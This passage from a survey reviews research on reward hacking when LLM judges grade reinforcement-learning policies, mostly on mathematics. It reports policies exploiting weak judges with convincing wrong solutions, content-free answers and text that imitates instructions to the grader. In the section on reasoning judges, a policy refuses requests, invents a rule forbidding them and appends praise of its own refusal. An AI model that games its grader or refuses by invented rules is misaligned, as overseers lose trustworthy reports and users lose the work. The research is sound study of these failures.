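Rad and colleagues' equations allow a judge's error rates to change during training, but their experiments keep the rates constant. In practice, the solutions that the judge grades change as the policy changes, so its error rates could change too. Zhou and colleagues found a false positive rate of 32% for a weak policy's solutions and 83% for a strong policy's. If the judge accepted 95% of correct solutions in both cases, its J would fall from 0.63 to 0.12, and the training signal before the division by σ would shrink to about a fifth of its size.

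Those figures come from two different policies, not one policy at two stages of training, so the fall during a real run could be smaller, or larger if the policy learns what this particular judge misses. If J fell below zero, further training would undo earlier progress. Measuring J only on the untrained policy's solutions can't rule this out, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own solutions at the start and end of training.

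### When errors follow a pattern

GRPO compares a solution only with other solutions to the same problem, so the effect of the judge's errors depends on its J on that problem. Suppose a judge has a J of 0.8 on 90% of the problems and −0.1 on the other 10%, all in geometry. Its average J is high, at 0.71, but its rewards would push the policy towards wrong answers in geometry.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with designed patterns of grading errors. Some patterns only delayed learning, others made it stall at a lower accuracy, and others made accuracy collapse. Neither the overall error rate nor J predicted which would happen. Rejecting correct answers across a whole domain was enough to cause a stall. The collapses happened when the grader accepted wrong answers that the model could learn to produce.

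Zhu and Kang studied a more natural pattern of errors in mathematics by replacing correct entries in the answer key with wrong answers that the model tended to give. A random wrong number would rarely match anything the model wrote, but these answers came up often and earned a reward each time. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. A correction designed for random errors didn't help, even when it used the true error rates.

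### How twelve verdicts changed a whole category

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* provides the most detailed evidence on which errors spread to new problems, though it concerns factual questions rather than mathematics. Yue and Vance ran GRPO 814 times on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models answered short questions from memory or said "I don't know". An answer earned one point if the grader accepted it and zero if not, and "I don't know" always earned half a point.

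False positives on individual answers had little effect on other questions. In one test, the grader accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the models' wrong answers to the training questions, because the models had memorised wrong answers that it accepted. On new questions it accepted 35–36%, as expected by chance.

Rejecting correct answers had a different effect when the rejections fell on one kind of question. Judges doubted answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included twelve of this kind that the models answered correctly. The researchers made two versions of one judge's verdicts by hand, one accepting all twelve answers and the other rejecting them all, and trained the Llama model three times with each. They then tested it on new questions about former states that it had answered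 correctly before training. The model refused to answer 5% of them after training with the first version and 90% after training with the second.

Twelve verdicts barely change a grader's overall J. The usual statistics would not have revealed the problem either, since the model said "I don't know" to 8% of new questions in the first case and 6% in the second. Models trained by strict judges also still knew most of the capitals they had declined to name. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", those models correctly answered at least 90% of the questions they had refused.

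A vote among five judges did not help, even though the panel was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges had low confidence in the same answers, so when the researchers made the panel strict enough to accept only 35% of answers, it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve. The two models trained with this panel as the grader refused to give 85% and 95% of the capitals of former states that they had known.

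The spread of an error to new questions depended largely on whether the model could recognise the pattern. In another test, the grader rejected 80% of the correct answers to eight kinds of question and 20% of the correct answers to other kinds. At least three-quarters of the effect on the training questions carried over to new questions of the eight kinds. When the grader instead targeted a random half of the questions of every kind, almost none of the effect carried over. The rejections also had to be frequent, since rejecting 80% of the correct answers of one kind raised refusals on new questions of that kind by 39 percentage points, while rejecting 50% raised them by only 10.

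### Whether this could happen in mathematics

A mathematics judge would have the same effect only if its false negatives fell mainly on a topic or method that the policy can recognise. That is plausible, since two of the judges in Gonzalez and colleagues' study gave complex analysis proofs lower marks than the experts did. The judge would also have to reject most correct solutions of that kind, and a judge can give marks that are somewhat too low on average without doing so.

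The policy would also need an alternative that scores higher than the solution the judge rejects. In the factual experiments, it could always say "I don't know" for half a point. Mathematics training usually has no such option, and when the judge rejects every solution in a group, the policy doesn't even learn to avoid the topic.

The judge's errors could also depend on the method a solution uses. Suppose a policy writes eight correct solutions to a geometry problem, four with coordinates and four with a classical argument about angles, and the judge accepts only the four that use coordinates. Those get an advantage of about +0.94 and the others get −0.94. Over many problems, the policy would stop using the classical method, and its accuracy would fall only on problems where coordinates don't work well.

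The effects of false positives might spread further in mathematics than they did in the factual experiments, because a model rewarded for dividing by *x* without ruling out zero can repeat that mistake in thousands of problems, while a wrong capital affects only one question. The closest parallel in the factual experiments is a grader that rewarded wrong answers for being long, and about two-thirds of that effect carried over to new questions.

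Nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment in mathematics. Yue and Vance looked for the effect in one other task, deciding which requests to refuse. The judges' mistaken rejections there did not cluster in any category, so the researchers trained no models on it. They suggest checking a judge before training by having it grade answers that the untrained model gives consistently, then counting the rejections for each kind of question. In mathematics, the count would have to cover methods as well as topics.

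## How a policy learns to exploit its judge

A judge's false positive rate can rise during training even if the policy solves no more problems than before, because training changes which wrong solutions the policy writes.

Suppose a policy always solves 40% of its problems and never solves the rest. On the problems it can't solve, one solution in six is convincing and the others are clumsy. The judge accepts 90% of correct solutions, 80% of convincing wrong ones and 10% of clumsy ones, so at first it accepts about 22% of all wrong solutions and has a J of 0.68. When the policy makes a group of attempts at a problem it can't solve, none is correct, and the average score is about 0.22. Convincing attempts score 0.58 above that on average and clumsy ones 0.12 below, so training favors the convincing ones. If training continued until every wrong solution was convincing, the judge's pass rate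 would rise from 49% to 84% and its J would fall to 0.1, while the policy would still solve 40% of the problems.

The judge's pass rate is *sa* + (1 − *s*)*f*, where, as before, *s* is the policy's accuracy and *a* and *f* are the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions. Training can raise the pass rate by raising any of the three. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a study of models trained on their own verdicts, notes that the pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most 1 − *s*. The gap can therefore reach 80 percentage points for a policy that is wrong 80% of the time, but only 10 points for one that is wrong 10% of the time.

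### Earlier evidence from reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this kind of failure before prompted judges were common. At the time, developers mostly trained policies against *reward models*, which learn from human comparisons between pairs of answers and give each answer a score. Collecting enough human comparisons for the measurements was too expensive, so the OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and then optimised policies against the smaller models. The tasks were general instructions rather than mathematics.

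The large model's score, which served as the gold score, first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. When the policy wrote *n* answers and the small model picked the best, the gold score followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*).

With reinforcement learning, it followed

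*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*).

Here α controls the initial rise and β the later decline. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), so halving β would let optimisation go twice as far before it started to do harm. The researchers chose this curve using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it later fitted new results for *n* up to 60,000.

β shrank as the reward model grew, so larger reward models withstood more optimisation. The size of the policy mattered much less. Gold scores for a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and one with 6 billion peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

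Gao and colleagues show that if the small model's score were the true score plus well-behaved random noise, some of the optimisation would be wasted on the noise, but the gold score would never go down. They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the small model had learned from, where a habit such as preferring longer answers no longer goes with quality. This agrees with the experiments on reversed verdicts, in which random errors mostly slowed learning.

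More labelled data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of labelled comparisons and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In their experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the gain grew roughly as the square root of log *M*. Even with *p* at its maximum of 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by less than 40%. The formula also gives a rule for when to stop, because letting *K* grow beyond about log(*pM*) risks over-optimisation without raising the limit.

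### Small policies against fixed judges

A prompted judge usually has no training on the policy's outputs and may accept many wrong solutions from the first training step. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how fast and how far policies trained with GRPO exploit such a judge. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief training on worked GSM8K solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively. Eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters were given a problem and a solution, but no reference, and judged whether the final answer was correct. The reward was a rescaled measure of how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No". Each run lasted 150 to 250 steps, with eight solutions per group and no KL penalty.

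Wang set a cut-off for each of 12 pairings of judge and policy, at which the judge accepted 80% of the starting policy's correct solutions, and kept it fixed. The table shows nine of the pairings.

| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC at start | Wrong solutions accepted at start | Wrong solutions accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16.1% | 47% | 33% → 33% |
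| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 26.5% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 28.2% | 76% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 26.8% | 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 44.9% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 21.8% | 54% | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 35.9% | 78% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 54.7% | 99% | 61% → 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 55.5% | 98% | 61% → 43% |

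The false positive rate rose in every pairing, and accuracy didn't detectably improve in any. The largest average gain in accuracy at any point in training was 3.7 percentage points, about the size of the sampling error on 200 problems, so the early improvement that Gao and colleagues saw before the decline didn't appear here. Under the weakest OLMo judge, which has 1 billion parameters, the smaller policy's accuracy fell to 2% while the judge came to accept nearly all of its answers.

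Accuracy looked better in the training logs than on the held-out test. Under the Qwen2.5-7B judge, the share of correct solutions that the smaller policy wrote during training rose from 23% to a peak of 47%. During training, the software samples each word at random according to the policy's probabilities, whereas the held-out test always takes the most likely word. Training had made the policy more consistent, so its random samples came closer to the answers it already gave when the most likely word was always taken. After 50 steps against the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the larger policy's sampled accuracy had risen by 23 points, but its accuracy with the most likely words had risen by only 3.5, which could be chance. A developer who checked gold labels only on the training samples could easily mistake this greater consistency for learning.

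To check whether the training recipe was too short or too weak to teach anything, Wang repeated it twice for each policy with the answer key as the reward and tested the results on 500 problems. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its earlier lack of progress came from the judge. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), so it is unclear whether it could have learned anything from this recipe under any reward. But the recipe alone does not explain the smaller policy's collapse under the weak judges, because its accuracy stayed at about a third with the answer key.

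### What the judges accepted

At step 57, the Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted the larger policy's incorrect solution to a problem in which Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The task was to find how many they drew altogether. The solution correctly finds that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. The best judge in the study scored this solution 0.82 out of 1.

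Most of the accepted errors were of this ordinary kind. In a sample of 220 solutions that the judges had accepted and the answer key had marked wrong, 127 first went wrong in the plan, for example by leaving out a step, 54 in the arithmetic, and 28 by misreading a quantity. Another five were correct but had been marked wrong because the software picked out the wrong number as the final answer. Length doesn't explain the acceptances either, since in the 11 pairings that this sample covers, the wrong solutions that the judges accepted were shorter on average than those they rejected.

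The policies wrote solutions like these before training, and the judges already accepted some of them. This matches Zhang's conclusion that training against weak program tests selects existing errors rather than teaching new ones. Arithmetic slips made up about the same share of the sample under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge (9 of 40) as under the 1.5-billion one (10 of 40), so the policies don't seem to have specialised in sums that a weak judge can't do.

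### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that a policy trained against a fixed, weaker judge learned to exploit it, and did so faster when they weakened the judge further. One possible explanation is that the speed depends on the gap in capability between judge and policy, so a judge far more capable than its policy should resist exploitation for longer. Another is that the judge's own ability matters, whatever the policy. The result fits both explanations, because weakening the judge lowers its ability and also widens the gap.

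Wang therefore compared pairings for which the two accounts lead to different predictions. The gap is the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. For the Qwen2.5-3B judge and the smaller policy, this is ln(0.844/0.156) − ln(0.33/0.67), or about 2.40. *Depth* is the fraction of the distance from the starting false positive rate to 100% that the rate had covered by steps 101–150. A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, is a depth of 0.5. The table also gives the average number of training steps the rate took to cover 30% and 50% of that distance.

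| Judge and policy | Gap | Judge's AUC | Steps to 30% | Steps to 50% | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 0.5B policy | 2.40 | 0.844 | 17.4 | 25.8 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1.5B policy | 1.49 | 0.873 | 44.8 | 89.9 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.5B policy | 1.76 | 0.740 | 14.0 | 19.4 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 1.5B policy | 0.99 | 0.808 | 22.5 | 37.0 | 0.65 |

The first two rows form one comparison and the last two another. In both, the judge with the larger lead over its policy had a false positive rate that rose sooner and higher. In the first comparison, that judge reached the 50% mark 3.5 times as fast. This factor is somewhat inflated, because the Qwen2.5-7B judge's rate levelled off just below 50% and some runs never reached it. At the 30% mark the factor is 2.6, which still contradicts the idea that a large lead protects a judge.

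The evidence that the judge's own ability matters, rather than the gap, is weaker. Across all 12 pairings, the correlation with depth was −0.69 for AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 for the gap (−0.80 to 0.34). But with only two policies, the gap is the log-odds of the AUC minus one of two constants, so the two measures move together, and Wang couldn't formally separate them. Neither measure's correlation with the speed of exploitation was distinguishable from zero.

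AUC doesn't capture everything about a judge either. With the larger policy, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B had nearly the same AUC, about 0.70, but depths of 0.98 and 0.80. Within each model family the larger judge held up better, but judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families had depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 with the same policy. Wang also used AUC to predict the order of three judges held back until the end. The prediction was correct, but a random ranking would be correct one time in six.

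All of these judges gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first, which takes little compute but is probably one of the easiest setups to exploit. A judge that wrote out 5 + 8 + 28 before deciding would presumably have noticed the wrong total. The models were also very small by current standards, each pairing had only two to four runs, and all runs used the same dataset and prompt. The only judge smaller than its policy, Qwen3-0.6B, solved the problems about as well as the policy did (58.5% against 61%), so the study provides little evidence about judges that are clearly less capable than the models they grade.

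### A more accurate grader that failed in training

A judge with the answer key should easily reject the sum of 31. But reference-based judges have their own weaknesses, which a better score on ordinary answers doesn't reveal.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on competition problems with GRPO. A rule-based program compared each final answer with the key, and a small judge model rechecked the answers the program rejected. The first judge was an ordinary reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the second was the same model after the researchers fine-tuned it to check answers. Among the answers the program rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the judge accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%.

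The fine-tuned model was a better checker than the ordinary model but a less effective reward. With the program alone, the policy's best average score on six benchmarks was 55.0. Adding the ordinary model raised this to 57.3, but adding the fine-tuned version raised it only to 55.6. After about 450 training steps with the fine-tuned judge, the reward rose sharply while the policy's real performance, as GPT-4o assessed it against the answer key, dropped steeply. The policy had stopped doing mathematics, and most of the answers the judge wrongly accepted were either a stray character or a long stretch of meaningless text.

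Huang and colleagues then tested many judges on 471 problems with 13 kinds of content-free answer, including text that only asserts its own correctness and text that imitates instructions to the grader. Larger general models mostly resisted them. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% on average, though the mathematics version of the same size accepted 12.0%. The most robust judges were xVerify models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, which were trained to output a verdict without writing any reasoning. When the researchers used the larger xVerify as the reward, its assessment stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Fine-tuning a judge therefore doesn't have to make it fragile. The fine-tuned verifier's accuracy figures didn't measure how it responded to answers that no honest attempt would produce.

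Puzzlingly, the policy never exploited the ordinary DeepSeek model, even though that model also accepted many of the content-free answers, between 5% and 26% of them for the six kinds that the paper reports in most detail. Huang and colleagues suggested that their policies weren't strong enough to find the model's weaknesses.

### Which weakness a policy finds first

Training can reinforce an answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction. A pattern's *propensity* is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow it. Its *exposure* is its propensity multiplied by the judge's false positive rate on it. With 256 responses in each training step,

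rewarded responses per step = 256 × propensity × false positive rate.

In one of their runs, the starting policy wrote one kind of content-free answer 2.13% of the time, and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems, which works out to 3.3 rewarded responses per step. The policy wrote another kind only 0.59% of the time, and the judge accepted it on 90% of problems, which works out to 1.4 rewarded responses per step. During training, the policy learned to exploit the first kind, even though the judge was more likely to accept the second.

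The policy in these experiments was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the problems had whole-number answers, and the judges saw the reference answer. The researchers studied 14 kinds of content-free answer. Without intervention, the policy produced only 19 such answers in 174,760 responses, so the researchers planted the patterns during a short round of fine-tuning. Each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these rates among the patterns so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how often judges accepted it. They recorded every exposure before training began.

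Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern with the highest false positive rate took hold first in 6 runs, and the pattern with the highest propensity did so in 2. In 5 runs, the first pattern to take hold led on neither measure. The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not fully independent. Lyu and colleagues added six runs from new starting points with only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors predicted different patterns. Exposure predicted the correct pattern in all six.

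Exposure, measured in rewarded responses per step, also predicted when exploitation would begin. The number of steps before it began was about 280 divided by the exposure, as if a pattern needed a roughly fixed number of rewards to take hold. No pattern with an exposure below 1.9 took hold within the 300 steps of a main run.

This accounts for the puzzle in Huang and colleagues' results. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against the same two judges. On two of the planted patterns, the fine-tuned judge had false positive rates of 63% and 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the ordinary model. On hard problems, the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs, but it learned to exploit the ordinary model only in the run where that model's highest exposure passed 1.9. On the policy's normal answers, the fine-tuned judge was again more accurate, with a balanced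 accuracy of 0.979 against 0.933.

All of the exploitation happened on hard problems, defined as those the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. In seven pairs, a pattern took hold only in the run on hard problems, and a pattern never took hold only in the run on easy problems. This is largely because GRPO gives rare acceptances the most weight. Early in training, judges accepted roughly 20% of responses to hard problems and 65% of responses to easy ones, so each accepted response had an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. A pattern also has to beat its group's average to gain. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time is far above average among failed attempts at a hard problem, but slightly below average among mostly correct solutions to an easy one. The hard and easy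 problems came partly from different collections, which could explain some of the difference.

Blocking one such weakness does not necessarily prevent exploitation. In four repeat runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected one pattern, and exploitation still took hold in every run. When the rule blocked the pattern that had dominated the original run, another became dominant with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Exposure had predicted the dominant pattern in three of the four runs.

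Exposure predicts which weakness a policy exploits first, but the policy may later switch to another. In four runs, the judge accepted the initially losing pattern more often than the winning one, and in three of these the losing pattern had replaced the winner by step 300. Once the first pattern fills most of each group, the group's average score rises to that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern the judge accepts more often can still spread. A long enough run may therefore end at the judge's worst weakness, provided the policy still occasionally writes that kind of answer.

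The study's main limitation is its use of planted patterns. Three runs without them produced no exploitation in 300 steps, so the experiments don't show how often a policy would find these answers unaided. Huang and colleagues' policy did find them unaided, but it was larger and trained for longer.

The same arithmetic may explain why Wang's policies kept writing fluent solutions instead of empty ones. A judge without a reference makes so many mistakes on ordinary solutions that a policy has little to gain from exploiting its stranger mistakes. Early in training, about 76% of the smaller policy's 64 responses per step were wrong, and the Qwen2.5-3B judge accepted about 26.5% of the wrong ones. The judge was therefore accepting about 13 wrong answers per step before any exploitation, out of a quarter as many responses as in Lyu and colleagues' runs.

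### Judges that reason before deciding

A judge that reasons at length before its verdict should be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general instructions, such as requests for essays, which have no answer key. As in Gao and colleagues' study, the gold scores came from a larger model, here gpt-oss-120b, which marked responses from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce these marks, some with reasoning and some without, and trained three policies, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against these judges.

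Policies trained against judges without reasoning, from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, all ended up with nearly perfect marks from the training judge and falling marks from the gold judge. Larger judges only delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak first. A KL penalty didn't prevent it. Policies trained against the two main reasoning judges did well with the gold judge too, and kept improving. The table shows how closely several judges agreed with the gold judge before training (100 is perfect) and what happened afterwards.

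| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' marks from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell as training went on |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with marking rubrics | 89.7 | Fell as training went on |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Stayed low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

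Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set did not predict how well a judge would resist exploitation. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less than the much larger judge without reasoning did, but policies trained with it earned far better marks. More reasoning also helped. Judges that wrote about 40 tokens (words or parts of words) before the verdict were exploited more severely than those that wrote about 200, and the strongest policies came from training with judges that wrote nearly 1,000.

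The best policy had started from Llama-3.1-8B, and its marks had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before rising sharply. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its responses, and in every one it refused the request, invented a rule that forbade it, made the response appear to end, and then added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. The gold judge gave these responses high marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions specifically to catch the trick. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as its judge, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

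So training against the reasoning judges still led the policy to exploit a weakness, one that the gold judge shared. The way these judges learned to reason probably contributed, since the ones that succeeded had copied the gold judge's reasoning and may have copied its weaknesses too. The other two policies didn't reach the same level, so the outcome also depends on where a policy starts.

On mathematics problems, an answer key would have exposed this policy immediately, because a refusal contains no answer to compare. Liu and colleagues had only another language model as their gold standard, and they found the problem by reading the responses.

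## Graders trained for the task and what policies gained from them

Training against a model judge can make a policy better at mathematics, and in a few cases checks against an answer key or by human graders have confirmed the improvement. The judge in these cases was either an ordinary model with a good marking scheme or a verifier that researchers had first trained to grade.

### Where flawed proofs and their labels come from

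A verifier has to learn from invalid proofs as well as valid ones. Textbooks and official solutions supply plenty of valid proofs, but few people publish invalid ones. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models produce proofs in four ways: writing one from scratch, rewording a reference proof, filling in steps that the researchers had hidden, and slightly changing the wording of an existing proof. Filling in hidden steps produced errors that were harder to notice, such as an unjustified transition in an otherwise standard argument.

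Three models then labelled the proofs, giving five verdicts on each, and the researchers kept only proofs on which all five agreed. People checked samples from each combination of problem source, method and author model, and discarded the combination if its labels were too unreliable. Eighteen of the 30 combinations passed, and their labels matched human judgment 94.3% of the time. This took less than 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more to mark all of the roughly 20,000 examples by hand. However, if all three models miss a flaw, the proof still enters the training data labelled as valid unless the human check catches it.

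On 238 proofs with human labels, training raised the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter verifier from 71.6% to 76.8%, and that of their 32-billion-parameter verifier from 72.5% to 82.4%. The smaller verifier's results by type of error imply that after training it accepted about 43% of the invalid proofs, down from 56%, and still accepted about 90% of the valid ones. Yang and colleagues used the verifiers to pick the best of several proofs, but not to train a policy.

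Researchers can also get flawed proofs by planting mistakes in correct ones, which is easier than finding mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 added subtle errors to proofs from the website ProofWiki, and OpenAI's o4-mini was trained with reinforcement learning to estimate how likely a proof was to be correct. On model-written solutions to the 2025 USAMO, the trained verifier's total marks differed from the experts' by an average of 5.9 points out of 42. That error was 46% smaller than before training, and smaller than o3's. Training also helped on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), but o3's marks were closer to the experts'. The same method barely improved three open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. This experiment didn't train a policy either, so the comparison with expert marks shows only that the verifier improved.

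*LeanPRM* (2026) trained verifiers on 10,634 proofs in ordinary language, with every step labelled by the proof checker Lean. They did better on four of five benchmarks than verifiers trained on the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The two training sets contain different kinds of solutions, so the labels may not explain all of the difference in results. The flawed examples in *LeanPRM*'s training set were all Claude's own mistakes, so they may cover only some of the errors that other models make.

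### Checking the verifier's objections

If the reward depends only on the verdict, a verifier can learn to reject bad proofs for invented reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, dealt with this by adding a second check. They started with 17,503 contest problems, had a DeepSeek model write and revise proofs, and asked experts to mark a sample. A complete proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw scored 0. The verifier saw no reference solution. It had to describe any faults and then give a score, and its reward was

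1 − |*s*′ − *s*|,

where *s*′ is the verifier's score and *s* the expert's. Suppose the expert gave a proof 0 because its induction step fails. A verifier that overlooks the induction step, invents an algebra mistake and also gives 0 would earn the full reward.

The researchers therefore had experts mark the verifier's reviews on whether the faults they described existed and justified the score. They trained another model, the *meta-verifier*, to reproduce these marks. They then trained the verifier again and multiplied its original reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so inventing a fault lowered the reward even if the score was right.

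The second check raised the average quality of the verifier's reviews from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The improvement in the reviews is somewhat uncertain, because the meta-verifier assigned the 0.96, and the verifier had learned to raise the meta-verifier's marks.

Kong and colleagues used a stronger second check when they trained their verifier. A model compared each of the verifier's reviews with an expert's written analysis of the same proof, and the reward depended on how well the two matched. This check requires an expert analysis of every training proof, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier can check reviews of proofs that no expert has read.

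Yang and colleagues' verifiers sometimes reached the right verdict after repetitive or garbled text, and rewarding this text could ruin the model within 5 to 10 training steps. They therefore used a separate model to detect such reviews, without checking the mathematics, and gave them no reward. These reviews made up 0.6% to 2.0% of the total in a sample from training.

### Training a prover against the verifier

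DeepSeek's policy writes a proof, reviews it and gives it a score. The reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof, plus 0.24 times a mark for the self-review. That mark depends on whether the faults listed in the self-review are real and how close the policy's score is to the verifier's. The table gives the rewards for a self-review with no other defects.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
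|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A policy that can't prove the theorem therefore earns more reward by reporting that it can't. But the reward compares the policy's score for its own proof with the verifier's score, so a wrong proof that the verifier accepts can still earn the full reward if the policy rates it correct.

As the policy improved, it wrote proofs that were harder to judge, and the researchers used these to retrain the verifier. The verifier reviewed each proof several times. The researchers then ran meta-verification several times on each review and took the majority verdict on whether the faults it reported were real. If enough of the reviews with the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no reported fault held up, it received a score of 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs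 or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. It can correct mistakes that the verifier makes only some of the time, but if every review misses a fault, the proof is still labelled wrongly.

The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human scored 90. Experts marked its proofs for both contests. The system wrote 64 proofs of each problem and reviewed each proof 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 reviews.

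The expert marks rule out that the system only appeared to succeed because its judge shared its errors. However, they measure the combined effect of training and search, so they don't show how much the policy gained from the verifier's rewards. In a test without revision, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of 91 other problems, but DeepSeek's own verifier did the marking.

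*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a similar reward, without the self-review, to train NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model. The resulting system combined the original model with two further-trained versions and took part in the 2026 IMO. Official graders gave it 30 out of 42 points, one above the gold medal cutoff.

During the search, the two trained versions gave eight verdicts each, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 were favourable. It accepted proofs of four problems, and the official graders gave all four full marks. The other two submissions earned one point each. Both the system's own verifier and a jury of models from three other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) overrated these two, putting the total at about 32. Using unrelated judges therefore did not remove the error.

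The researchers also used this jury's marks to test the 16-verdict rule on 300 difficult proofs. The rule accepted 1.1% of the proofs the jury considered wrong, but rejected 81.3% of those the jury considered correct. This strictness does little harm in a search, because the system can keep revising a rejected proof but stops looking for new candidates once it accepts a wrong one. Even so, one accepted proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and the jury gave it zero. All three versions of Nemotron had given it full marks eight times out of eight.

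The evidence that reinforcement learning itself helped is weaker. On 30 development problems, a search using only the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 180 out of 210, compared with 162 for the original model. The jury gave those marks, and the official graders graded only the combined system.

### A small prover with a fixed grader

*QED-Nano* used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as its judge, without training or updating it. The policy, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, first learned to imitate about 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. It then trained with GRPO on roughly 5,000 olympiad-style problems, making 16 attempts at each. The judge marked each proof from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro had written for that problem.

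The team chose this judge by how well it separated good and bad proofs of the same problem. Before comparing candidate judges with reference marks, they subtracted each problem's average mark, as GRPO does. By this measure, gpt-oss-20b had an average error of 1.19 points, and the larger gpt-oss-120b was only slightly better, at 1.16.

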